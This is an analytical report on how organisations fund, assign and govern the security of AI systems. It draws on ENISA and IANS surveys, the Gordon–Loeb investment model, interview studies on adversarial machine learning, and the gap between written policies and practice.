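### Compliance as a reason to spend

The best evidence on compliance comes from Europe and concerns cybersecurity in general. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, draws on answers from 1,080 professionals. Of the organisations they represented, 83% were large, and all worked in sectors that EU security law treats as highly critical, such as energy, banking and health.

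When asked what had most significantly driven their cybersecurity investment in the past year, 70% of organisations chose regulatory compliance, and 42% chose the next most common answer. Philippou and colleagues call compliance the main driver, but their *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document* (2025) shows that respondents could select up to three answers. Compliance may therefore have been the single most important driver for far fewer than 70%.

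The sample also makes that answer more likely, because ENISA surveyed sectors that the EU's NIS2 law covers. Organisations outside those sectors might give different reasons. Among the US organisations in the IANS survey whose budgets grew, 48% cited increased business or operational risk, and only 3% cited a major breach in their industry.

Security spending prompted by a law can still buy useful protection. For example, a monitoring system that a hospital installs because of NIS2 can detect attacks. In the ENISA survey, 45% of organisations said their investments had improved their compliance, 41% reported better risk management, 35% faster or more accurate detection and 26% better response to incidents. These figures may be too favourable because the organisations were judging their own purchases. BCG's results also suggest that compliance money pays for more than compliance software.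 BCG names growing compliance requirements as a cause of higher spending, but only 38% of its respondents expected to spend more on products for governance, risk and compliance.

Compliance may matter less once a company has caught up with a new law. For the coming year, the most common aims in the ENISA survey were better security tools (47%) and greater resilience (34%), and compliance was not among the top four. Philippou and colleagues take this as a sign that policy is steering investment in the right direction, though they note that these are only intentions. It could also mean that many companies had already paid for the compliance work. According to DataGuidance, most organisations in ENISA's previous survey expected either a one-off or a permanent budget increase to comply with NIS2. A one-off increase can pay for a monitoring system, but not for the staff needed to check its alerts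 in later years.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

These surveys show what organisations spend and why, but not how much they should spend. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model that weighs the cost of security against the losses it prevents. It needs three estimates:

- *v* is the probability of a breach in a year if the company spends nothing on security.
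- *L* is the loss from a breach.
- *α* measures how quickly spending reduces the probability.

In one simple version, spending *z* lowers the probability of a breach to *v*/(*αz* + 1). The company's expected total cost is its expected loss plus what it spends:

*vL*/(*αz* + 1) + *z*

Suppose *v* is 0.2, *L* is £5 million and *α* is 0.00001 per pound. Without security, the expected loss is £1 million a year. The first pound of spending reduces that loss by about £10, but each further pound achieves less than the one before. The company should stop when one more pound would prevent exactly one pound of expected loss, which happens when *αvL*/(*αz* + 1)² = 1. Solving for *z* gives the best amount to spend:

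*z\** = (√(*vαL*) − 1)/*α*

Here *vαL* is 10 and its square root is about 3.16, so the best spend is about £216,000.

| Spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 20% | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £100,000 | 10% | £500,000 | £600,000 |
| £216,000 | 6.3% | £316,000 | £532,000 |
| £400,000 | 4% | £200,000 | £600,000 |

A company that spends £400,000 is safer than one that spends £216,000, but the extra £184,000 prevents only £116,000 of expected loss. Under the model, the company should therefore spend £216,000 and accept a 6.3% chance of a breach. If a breach would cost £500,000 instead of £5 million, the company should spend nothing, because even the first pound would prevent no more than a pound of expected loss.

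Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of a breach. They showed that for both, the best spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without security, which is about £368,000 in this example. The curve used here has a lower ceiling of a quarter of the expected loss, or £250,000.

The ceiling depends on risk falling gradually as spending rises. If the only effective safeguard cost £900,000 a year and removed the whole risk, the company should buy it, even though that is 90% of its expected loss. Replacing the software around an agent can be like this, because a partial replacement may provide no protection.

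### When other people bear the loss

The calculation assumes that the company bears the whole £5 million loss. Customers may bear some of it, for example if thieves use their leaked addresses for fraud. And a company with only £2.5 million in assets can't pay for a £5 million loss, even if a court orders it to.

If the company bears half the loss, it puts £2.5 million into the formula and its best spend falls to about £124,000. The probability of a breach rises from 6.3% to 8.9%. The company's own costs are lower than if it spent £216,000, but the total cost to everyone, including customers, rises from £532,000 to about £571,000. If the company bears only a tenth of the loss, it does best to spend nothing.

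If a regulator requires the company to spend £216,000, the company's own expected costs rise by about £27,000 a year and the other victims' expected losses fall by about £65,000. The requirement saves about £38,000 a year overall, but the company has good reason to oppose it.

A breach at a company that runs other firms' computer systems or security can spread to many clients, so the model would predict that such companies underspend somewhat on security. In the ENISA survey, 43% of them had not tested their own security in the past year, though a lack of skilled staff could also explain the missing tests.

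Making the company pay for everyone's losses would give it the same incentive without a regulator having to choose a figure. But this doesn't work if the company can't pay, or if customers can't prove which breach exposed their addresses. A required minimum is more useful in those cases.

The case for a minimum depends on how the money is spent. If the company spent the extra £93,000 on documents that did not make a breach less likely, the total cost to everyone would rise to about £663,000, which is more than without the rule. A fixed minimum will also be too high for some companies and too low for others, because their losses differ. Most of the instruments described earlier require particular controls or processes instead of an amount of money. This can direct spending towards safeguards that work, as long as the people who write the rules know which ones do.

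### Why a certificate can come first

The model so far includes only the losses that security prevents. A certificate can also bring in sales, even if it does little to prevent a breach. In the ENISA survey, 63% of organisations required suppliers to meet security standards and hold certificates, making this the most common measure against supply-chain risk.

Suppose the company in the example has spent nothing on security and has £40,000 available. It could pay engineers to limit what its agent can do, which under the model lowers the probability of a breach from 20% to 14.3%. Or it could buy a certificate that lowers the probability only to 19.8% but lets the company win contracts worth £300,000 a year in profit.

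| Use of £40,000 | Expected loss prevented | Extra profit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | £286,000 | £0 | £246,000 |
| Certificate | £10,000 | £300,000 | £270,000 |

The company gains more from the certificate, although the engineering would prevent far more harm. If other people bore half the loss, the engineering would save the company only £143,000, and the certificate would take priority even if the contracts brought in £150,000. The certificate's return may also seem more certain, because the sales team can name the customers who are waiting for it.

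A company with enough money should pay for both the engineering and the certificate, since each returns more than it costs. The two compete when the budget is fixed, as it was for many organisations in the IANS survey. A company that already spends £216,000 on engineering might have to take £40,000 from that sum to pay for a certificate. Because the last £40,000 was the least productive part of the engineering budget, losing it raises the expected loss by only about £46,000. The certificate itself prevents about £4,000 of loss, so contracts worth £42,000 in profit would justify the switch.

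A company can therefore put the certificate first without being careless or mistaken about security, but it would be wrong to then treat the certificate as a substitute for the engineering. If it took another £40,000 from the engineers the next year, the expected loss would rise by a further £61,000, because their remaining work is more valuable than the work already cut.

### What the model leaves out

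Nobody knows the breach probability used in the formula, because companies often keep thefts quiet and an attack that worked on one agent may fail on another. With the other figures unchanged, the formula would justify spending about £58,000 at a breach probability of 5% and about £347,000 at 40%.

Moderate errors in estimating the probability cost a company fairly little. If the true probability is 20% and the company guesses 10% or 40%, its total cost is about £38,000 a year above the minimum. But if it guesses 2%, it spends nothing on security and its total cost is about £468,000 above the minimum. A company with no data on agents could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

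The effect of spending is just as uncertain, and the recommended budget falls if that effect is either much larger or much smaller than assumed. If each pound were ten times as effective, the company should spend only £90,000, because it would soon be well protected. If each pound were a tenth as effective, it should spend nothing. A large budget may therefore mean that a company takes security seriously, or that it has chosen expensive safeguards when a cheap one, such as the retailer's $50 limit, would do. The model helps set the size of the budget, but it does not account for how well the safeguards are chosen.

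The model also ignores how attackers respond to defences. If two shops use similar agents and one limits its refunds, thieves may move to the other. The first shop then gains more than the model predicts, while the total amount stolen may hardly change. If the thieves instead find a way around the new safeguard, it protects the shop less than the model predicts.

Their costs can change too. BCG points out that recent AI models can help find and exploit software vulnerabilities at speeds that were hard to imagine a few years ago. If such tools doubled the probability of a breach without security spending from 20% to 40%, a company that had correctly chosen to spend £216,000 would face a 12.6% chance of a breach instead of 6.3%. It should then spend another £131,000, but if it sets its budget once a year, it may have to wait months for the money.

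## Who is responsible for the security of AI systems

For a company to improve its security with another £131,000, someone has to notice the need, approve the money, and turn it into safeguards that work. Different people often do these jobs. In surveys about who is "responsible" for AI security, the word can refer to any of them, so the results are easy to misread.

### Four kinds of responsibility

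| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it at the furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for AI governance | Answering to the board for how the company uses AI, including privacy, fairness and legal compliance | Chief operating officer |
| Authority over security decisions | Delaying a launch, refusing a permission, switching the agent off | Head of online sales |
| Budget | Approving money for tests, tools and staff | Chief information officer (CIO), who runs the IT department |
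| Doing the work | Limiting permissions, testing the agent, reading alerts | Two security engineers |

Suppose the two engineers discover on a Friday that the refund tool accepts any order number. They can't postpone Monday's launch. The head of online sales can, but she has promised the board that date. The CIO would pay for the repair if anyone told him, and the chief operating officer will have to explain the resulting theft. All of them could honestly tell a pollster that they were responsible for the agent's security.

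AI governance also covers subjects other than security, such as privacy and copyright. The executive accountable for it may spend most of their time on privacy complaints and copyright, and leave defence against attacks to the CISO. A CISO who is not accountable for AI governance may therefore still make all the decisions about protecting the company's AI systems from attack.

### Large and small companies

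In a report published on 20 October 2026, IANS and Artico Search examined who leads AI security and who is accountable for AI governance. Among companies with annual revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% have a head of AI security, with 18% making it a dedicated post and 47% combining it with another leadership role, according to *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026). *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) gives the number of respondents and shows which executives hold primary accountability for AI governance.

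| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Has a head of AI security | CISO accountable for AI governance | CIO accountable for AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 9% | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 65% | 7% | 18% |

In the largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%. That is about 16 of the 73 respondents, compared with 13 for the CIO, so a few different answers would change the order. The CISO's share fell from 26% to 7%, a drop too large to explain by chance in the same way.

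Large companies often have a head of AI security but seldom make the CISO accountable for AI governance. Both findings make sense if the head of AI security works under the CISO while another executive is accountable for the company's overall use of AI. Small companies have fewer executives to share the work. A company whose security budget includes only about $30,000 a year for AI can't hire a head of AI security with that money, so the CISO probably handles both AI security and AI governance.

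An organisation's size does not seem to determine whether it has someone in charge of AI governance. In each of the three groups, between 14% and 19% of CISOs said that no single executive was accountable for it (Hinton gives the lower figure as 15%). Between 43% and 48% had no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI. A board can deal with AI in its existing audit or risk committee, so this second finding is less worrying than it may look.

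In April, IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argued that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO" because security leaders combine technical knowledge with experience of managing risk. IANS sells advice to security leaders and Artico recruits them, so both gain if companies give CISOs larger jobs. But most of the CISOs who answered the October survey said that AI governance belonged to somebody else or to nobody, and this result is more believable because it runs against the two firms' interest.

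Only CISOs answered the questions about AI, so the results exclude organisations without one. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, 49% of organisations had a CISO role, up from 31% in 2023. A company with no one running its security seems less likely to have made someone responsible for its AI, so the share of all companies with no one responsible for AI may be higher than 19%.

### How two polls can disagree

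In a 2025 poll by Acuvity, which sells AI security software, CISOs ranked fourth among those responsible for AI security, at 14.5%. In a study by the Cloud Security Alliance and Google, 53% of respondents said that security teams led the protection of AI. The two results suggest very different levels of involvement by security specialists.

Both findings could be true of the same companies. Suppose that the security team sets up and runs the safeguards in 106 of 200 companies (53%), and that in 29 of those 106 (14.5% of the 200) the CISO also has the final decision. In the other 77, the security team carries out decisions made by the CIO, a data executive or a product manager. A poll about who protects AI would then give 53% for the security team, and a poll about who has the final say would give 14.5% for the CISO.

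Survey results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. "Security team" includes the CISO and their staff, and a company can have a security team without a CISO. A long list of job titles also divides responses among more options, so fourth place may be only a percentage point or two behind second.

Respondents also see different parts of their company. If the Cloud Security Alliance, an association for people who work on cloud security, drew its respondents largely from that field, they would have seen their own colleagues protecting AI systems every day. A data scientist at the same company might have named the data team. Neither poll can show whose view is better. It would be more useful to ask each company who can stop a launch, who pays for tests, who runs them and who explains a failure to the board.

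### What builders of AI systems told researchers

Interviews with the people who build and secure AI systems give a better idea of what happens below executive level. Most of these interview studies concern adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, such as poisoning its training data or giving it inputs designed to cause errors.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). They asked to speak to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of securing the organisation's systems, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 said AI security was important to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about targeted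 phishing emails and malware than about attacks on models, which the analyst thought looked "futuristic".

That order of priorities was defensible in 2020, when criminals were breaking into companies by email every day and few had reason to attack a model. But organisations also tended to assume that somebody else had secured their AI systems. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular toolkits, such as Google's TensorFlow, to be secure because large companies had published them. One organisation that rented its machine learning expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. Yet when the researchers asked each organisation which attack would harm it most, none chose an attack through the supply chain.

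Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 25 out of 28.) Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity firms, and another 12 worked in fields such as health, banking and government. Companies with less reason than these to think about attackers had probably done less to secure their models.

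In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) looked at much smaller companies. They interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, some of them colleagues, and asked them to draw their system and mark where an attacker might strike. Four thought responsibility for dealing with attacks on models lay outside their own team. One called such attacks a concern for other teams, and another thought the client was the more likely victim. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack them, and nine believed they already had something in place that worked as a defence.

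The drawings and explanations help show why people passed the problem on. Participants often mixed up attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the company's model, although an ordinary user could have uploaded the harmful data. Someone who pictures the attack as a break-in will naturally leave it to whoever secures the servers. At the retailer, this would mean relying on the IT department to stop poisoned support conversations, which customers can type into the chat window without breaking into anything.

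Some of these companies were safer than their staff realised because they had people check the model's output or retrained the model regularly. They did this to improve quality, but it can also make attacks harder. If nobody at a company knows that these practices help security, it may drop them to save money.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the same researchers (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) tested some of these ideas on a larger sample of 139 practitioners. They looked for factors related to how many of seven kinds of precaution a company had taken, such as documentation and incident plans. The number was related to whether respondents had seen someone get around their AI system, how likely they thought an attack was, and how far their company had got in deploying models. It was not significantly related to company size.

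This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that only large organisations were ready to assign staff, because a firm of ten people can write an incident plan without hiring anyone. The link with past incidents could mean that companies make someone responsible for security after an incident, but companies that take more precautions may also notice more incidents. The survey also counted precautions without checking them, so a plan that nobody had read for years would still count.

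Confirmed attacks were rare. About 17% of respondents had seen someone circumvent their AI, but only five described what the researchers recognised as an attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In another case, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. A security team that watches for intruders would have had difficulty preventing this, as would data scientists who receive the labels already finished.

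### Three barriers to defending models

Researchers already knew that few companies defended their models, but knew less about why. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for 90 minutes each. They recruited participants on the freelancing site Upwork and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Mink and colleagues identified three barriers to defending models.

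Nothing in the participants' work led them to learn about attacks on machine-learning models. They learned what a project, training course or degree required, which almost never included these attacks. For several people, compliance training was the only source of security knowledge, and it covered passwords, phishing and access to data. One participant had taken security courses only to convince big clients that the company cared about data privacy. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning that clients could have asked for. The exception among the participants was a defence contractor whose team met such attacks regularly and had to persuade its own data suppliers that the attacks were real.

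People who wanted to learn about machine learning security had few useful resources. Research papers required too much prior knowledge and seldom explained how to use a technique in a working product, while blogs and podcasts described attacks without explaining the defences. Participants usually took their questions to colleagues, but only the defence contractor reported having colleagues who specialised in machine learning security.

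The second barrier was that participants could not judge their own risk. They measured their models' accuracy on ordinary data, which indicates little about how the models behave under attack. One participant offered colleagues a treat if they could break his model, but such informal testing mostly finds odd inputs and honest mistakes. Only one participant had deliberately tested a model against attackers, and none monitored a model for attacks once it was in use.

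Some participants also misjudged how much access an attacker needed. One, whose firm let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to get deep into the company's systems to feed a model deceptive inputs, but an attacker could have developed such inputs by sending queries like any customer. Another, who worked with sensitive banking data, relied on the security team as a first line of defence, although the team's general protections would not stop a client from extracting data by querying the model.

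The third barrier was the way companies organised and rewarded the work. It had several parts:

- Teams worked apart. Data scientists often did not know how other teams had gathered their data, and the people who gathered it did not know what the models would do with it. One participant said of the security team, "We have never worked on a project together."
- Nobody had the job. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting the model, participants variously suggested the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company.
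- Other goals came first. Projects were short, specialists were expensive, and some defences made models less accurate. A participant who built models for a bank expected the security staff to adapt because any loss of accuracy would cost the bank money.
- Ready-made defences were hard to find. Participants said they would look for them in the toolkits and cloud services they already used, but none knew of any.

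The separation of teams is a particular problem with poisoned data, because the attack enters in one place and does its damage in another. Each team can do its job competently without anyone seeing the whole attack. Suppose a customer plants examples in the retailer's support conversations. The customer service department stores the conversations, a data scientist selects some of them to adjust the model, and months later the online sales team notices strange refunds. Customer service did not know that its archive would train a model, the data scientist assumed that an internal archive was safe, and the sales team has no access to the training data.

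When no one was responsible for the security of AI systems, some people acted on their own initiative, like the engineer who removed private information from a dataset because they thought somebody should. Others kept strictly to their assigned tasks. Those who took the initiative did some good, but the company had no way of knowing what they had done, or of replacing their work when they left.

All 21 participants came from one freelancing site, so the study can't show how common each barrier is, and Mink and colleagues did not try to measure that. Freelancers may also know less about a client's security team than permanent staff do, which would exaggerate the isolation they reported. Most participants built forecasting or classification systems. An engineer who connects a rented language model to a refund tool may never handle training data, and needs to know about prompt injection and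 permissions instead.

### From forecasting models to language models

Some later studies rely on older evidence. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a university's alumni message board and a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Participants with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but the study found no such link for those with a background in machine learning itself.

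Twelve people are far too few to establish that no link exists. Experience in security met the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.035), and experience in machine learning narrowly missed it (p = 0.056). Still, the result fits what Mink and colleagues heard. If the people who understand attacks and the people who understand the model work in different departments, giving either department sole responsibility leaves out knowledge the other has.

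*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026) reports a trial of three threat modelling methods on a small firm's own system, which uses generative AI. The researchers checked the results against a published list of the ten main risks for language model applications. They then asked seven members of the development team to rate the methods and say whether each had revealed threats the team would probably have missed, and what would have to change before they could use it in their normal work. This approach makes developers responsible for assessing risk, which most of Mink's participants were unable to do. However, the trial covered only one firm and researchers were there to help, whereas a team preparing for a launch would have to find time to do the work alone.

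### Suppliers and customers

Companies can also leave security to each other, so that none takes responsibility for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, questioned 272 experts in rounds and let them reconsider after seeing the group's answers. The experts mostly held model developers primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities in AI systems. One expert disagreed, arguing that the vulnerability is in the system around the model, so the companies that deploy it must manage the risk.

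With the refund agent, each side is right about a different weakness, since only the supplier can train the model to resist planted instructions better and only the retailer can make the refund tool check whose order it is refunding. But attackers may still fool a model that the supplier has trained well, so it is safer for a retailer to act on the dissenting expert's view, which leads it to fix what it can control.

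Cloud computing companies have long published lists of which protections they provide and which they leave to the customer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers of AI agents, by contrast, often leave security to vague instructions for the model, or to users who can't fully judge the risks. A written division of duties would at least show customers which protections the supplier doesn't provide.

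In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), one participant said that a company can test its own security but has to take a supplier's on trust, even after visiting the supplier's data centre. The participant concluded that the company could not assure its clients that its AI systems were secure. A shop that rents an AI refund agent from a retailer has to trust both the retailer and a model supplier with which the shop has no contract.

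### Ownership and confidence

If unclear responsibility leaves work undone, companies where someone is clearly responsible for AI security should be better protected. Zeltser and Yu found that organisations without an accountable person more often lacked dedicated controls. IANS and Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 and compared those who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months with those who were pessimistic. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the differences.

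| What the CISO reported | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined ownership of AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| Control of the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| Senior leaders with a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| A fully staffed security team | 41% | 9% |

The rows match the different kinds of responsibility fairly well. Optimists more often had a settled owner for security, a budget they could direct and people to do the work. But most optimists did not have a full team, so staffing alone can't explain their confidence.

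The same CISOs rated their current risk out of 10. Those with mature AI security programmes averaged 3.7 and those with the least mature averaged 7.8, but these ratings had little to do with how the CISOs expected to cope over the next two years. IANS (2026) headlined its announcement of the results with the claim that organisational readiness, "not more controls", builds confidence in AI.

The survey can't show what builds confidence, because IANS, like Zeltser and Yu, asked everyone only once. A CISO who has just lost an argument about an AI launch may be pessimistic about both the leadership and the future. The groups are also small. Even if the 113 CISOs were a random sample and split evenly, the 34-point gap in ownership would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

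More importantly, a CISO with a clear mandate and a generous budget could feel well prepared even while the refund tool accepted any order number. Organisations with better governance may also be more exposed, because they may have more agents to protect. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud study finds governance maturity is strongest predictor* reports that 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies were early adopters of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies.

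### Accountability without authority

Making someone responsible for the security of an AI system does little good if they can't change the system. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' concern that CISOs could take the blame for incidents they had no power to prevent. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) describes how this can happen. Companies adopted generative AI under competitive pressure before they had rules for it, and security teams became responsible for decisions they had not made. A CISO may not hear about a chatbot until customers are already using it, when recommending that the company withdraw it is much harder than recommending a delay would have been.

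Employees lower in an organisation may also lack the authority to get security problems fixed. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) cites earlier research in which the governance of machine learning often fell to informal "compliance champions", employees who explain legal expectations to engineers but have few resources and no formal authority. In Ren and colleagues' study of Chinese red teams, six junior testers on a government project faced 17 senior engineers, and another company's red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who reports that the refund account is open to thieves is poorly placed to insist that someone secure it.

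According to *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Ryan Whelan of the consulting firm Accenture favours a single executive with full power to keep the use of AI in check, who would regularly discuss both the risks and the business case with the board. Such an executive would help the retailer's engineers on that Friday afternoon, because they would know whom to call and that person could postpone the launch. BSI, a British standards body that also sells certification, thinks the title matters less than whether the person or team has real power, enough resources and the ability to work across departments.

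Several of Mink's interview participants already believed that security was someone else's job, and appointing one executive as head of AI security would give them more reason to think so. That executive could not know that customer service had started passing its archive to the data scientists unless someone involved mentioned it. Mink and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also promote security advocates within the machine-learning teams. An advocate would need time set aside for the work and direct access to someone who can stop a release. Otherwise, the company will have created another compliance champion.

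The retailer could settle much of this on one page before the launch. The page would list who may delay a release, who pays for urgent repairs, which engineers test the agent and which executive reports to the board, with a deputy for each. The retailer should also have whoever is on duty one Saturday night try to switch off the refund tool. This would show whether that person can use their authority immediately or has to wait until Monday for a password.

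## Requirements adopted on paper and not carried out

The retailer's one-page list might say that whoever is on duty can switch off the refund tool at any hour. If that person has never had the password, the company has a policy–practice gap: it adopted a requirement on paper and nobody carried it out. (A means–ends gap is a different problem, in which people carry out a requirement and the system is no more secure for it.)

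Several surveys seem to show a wide gap between policy and practice in AI security. However, most of them count organisations with policies and organisations with safeguards separately, so it is unclear whether the same organisations have both.

### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and written procedures) from its day-to-day work. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structure because laws, professions and public opinion expect it, rather than to coordinate the work, as earlier theories held. An organisation with the expected procedures looks responsible and can defend itself against claims of negligence. This brings it support and resources whether or not the procedures achieve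 anything.

The procedures organisations are expected to adopt are general, though, and real work is full of special cases, so following them to the letter can get in the way of the work. An organisation that refuses to adopt them loses support, and so does one that adopts them and openly admits they don't fit. Meyer and Rowan thought most organisations in this position settle on "decoupling", which means keeping the procedures but letting staff work as the job requires. The arrangement lasts only if nobody looks too closely, so managers assume everyone is acting in good faith and inspections become a formality. Meyer and Rowan observed that outsiders such as accrediting bodies and government agencies also tend to accept credentials at face value.

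Suppose a customer asks the retailer whether it has an AI security policy, and the retailer writes one that requires a two-day security test before every change to the agent. The retailer's developers change the agent's prompt three times a week, so they skip the test. The customer has its answer and the developers meet their deadlines, so neither has much reason to ask for the test records.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and less where customers can easily inspect what they buy. AI security is closer to the first case, since a shop that rents the refund agent can't see how the refund tool works. But Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall, because committed staff often make things work informally. Developers who skip the test for a spelling correction but run it for a new payment feature are breaking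 the policy, though the agent may be only slightly less secure as a result.

The gap between policy and practice can also be unintentional. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone planning it. The retailer's managers might publish a testing rule they know nobody will follow, or they might forget to send it to the developers. An auditor would find the same missing tests in both cases, but a reminder would fix only the second.

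Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, accepted that organisations adopt policies they do not carry out, but argued that they faced growing pressure to carry them out. They thought researchers had concentrated on this policy–practice gap and overlooked the means–ends gap, in which people follow policies to little effect. They considered the means–ends gap more common and more consequential. If that holds for AI security, unused policies may be a smaller problem than ineffective ones that people follow.

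### What would count as evidence

To demonstrate a policy–practice gap, a researcher has to show that an organisation has a rule covering a particular system and that people there did not follow it. At the retailer, the evidence might be a dated policy requiring a test before each change, a log of 12 later changes, and records of only four tests, which leaves eight tests missing. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, auditors check for this kind of failure, but only in the items they sample.

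An organisation that never adopted a rule has no gap between policy and practice, however insecure it is. This applies to many of the British firms that told DSIT they had no security practices specific to AI. There is also no gap when an organisation's policy exempts low-risk systems and it leaves them untested. Practice sometimes exceeds policy, as when an engineering-led team tests everything although no rule requires it.

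### Frameworks, tests and encryption

The security company Tenable commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance to survey 1,025 IT and security professionals in May 2025. According to Tenable's *How Rapid AI Adoption Is Creating an Exposure Gap*, 51% of organisations followed frameworks such as the EU AI Act or NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but only 26% did AI-specific security testing and 22% encrypted their AI data. Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, concludes that organisations may satisfy a compliance checklist and still leave critical data vulnerable.

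Respondents were describing the measures their organisation took to secure its AI in the cloud. The published totals don't show which organisations took which measures, and quite different patterns could produce them:

| Of every 100 organisations | If all the testers follow a framework | If testing is unrelated to frameworks | If none of the testers follow a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a framework and test | 26 | 13 | 0 |
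| Follow a framework, don't test | 25 | 38 | 51 |
| Test without a framework | 0 | 13 | 26 |
| Do neither | 49 | 36 | 23 |

In every column, 51 organisations follow a framework and 26 test. In the first column, about half of those that follow a framework also test and nobody else does, so frameworks might be prompting companies to test. In the last column, none of the 26 that test follows a framework, which would look much more like compliance for show. Counting the organisations in each combination of answers, known as a cross-tabulation, would show which pattern is correct.

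The totals imply that at least 25 of the 51 followers report no AI-specific testing, which is the figure in the most favourable column. This is a gap between policy and practice only if the framework, or the company's own policy, required those 25 to test. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. Tenable's article also doesn't state whether respondents could select every measure that applied. If they could choose only a few, a company might have tested its systems and left that answer out.

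The encryption figure may understate how many companies encrypt their AI data. Campus Technology's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025) describes the measure as "classifying and encrypting AI data", so a company that encrypted its data without sorting it by sensitivity might not have selected it.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Google, 65% of organisations with comprehensive AI governance policies were already training staff on AI tools. Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) reports that organisations with formal governance are three times as likely as others to train staff on AI security tools. Policies and practice therefore seem to go together to some extent, which would not be expected if the policies were only for show. About a third of the organisations with comprehensive policies were not training staff, but some of their policies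 may not have required it.

IBM's research on data breaches comes closer to the standard because it covers policy and missing practice in the same organisations. Of 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025, IBM (2025) found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. Among those with a policy, only 34% regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, meaning tools that employees use without approval. The National Law Review adds that fewer than half of the organisations with policies had a process for approving AI deployments. The policies may never have mentioned audits, in which case staff were following a weak policy. The missing approval process is harder to excuse, since an AI governance policy should set out who may approve deployments. Organisations that have not been breached may do better.

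Check Point's *Securing the AI Transformation* (2026) reports that 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies and 14% actively enforced and audited them. If the 14% all belong to the 45%, then 31 of every 45 organisations with a policy, or 69%, did not both enforce and audit it. This is the most direct survey evidence of a gap between policy and practice because it concerns the policies themselves, although the 69% would include a company that enforced its policy but hadn't yet audited it. The report ends with a five-step plan for moving to a unified security architecture, which Check Point sells.

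### Leaders and practitioners

A gap between policy and practice might also show up as disagreement between the people who announce a policy and those who would have to carry it out. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) compares the answers of 57 senior security executives with those of 536 IT and security professionals, in a survey sponsored by the vendor Backslash Security. Answering an identically worded question, half of the executives said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, against 36% of the practitioners. Bromiley concludes that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal".

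He doesn't consider a third explanation, that the two groups may work for different organisations. SANS surveyed the executives separately and did not match them with their own staff. Companies that employ a CISO tend to be larger, and larger companies may be more likely to have a programme. Suppose 60% of large organisations and 25% of small ones have one. If 71% of the executives and 31% of the practitioners worked for large organisations, the survey results would be 50% and 36% even if everyone described their employer correctly.

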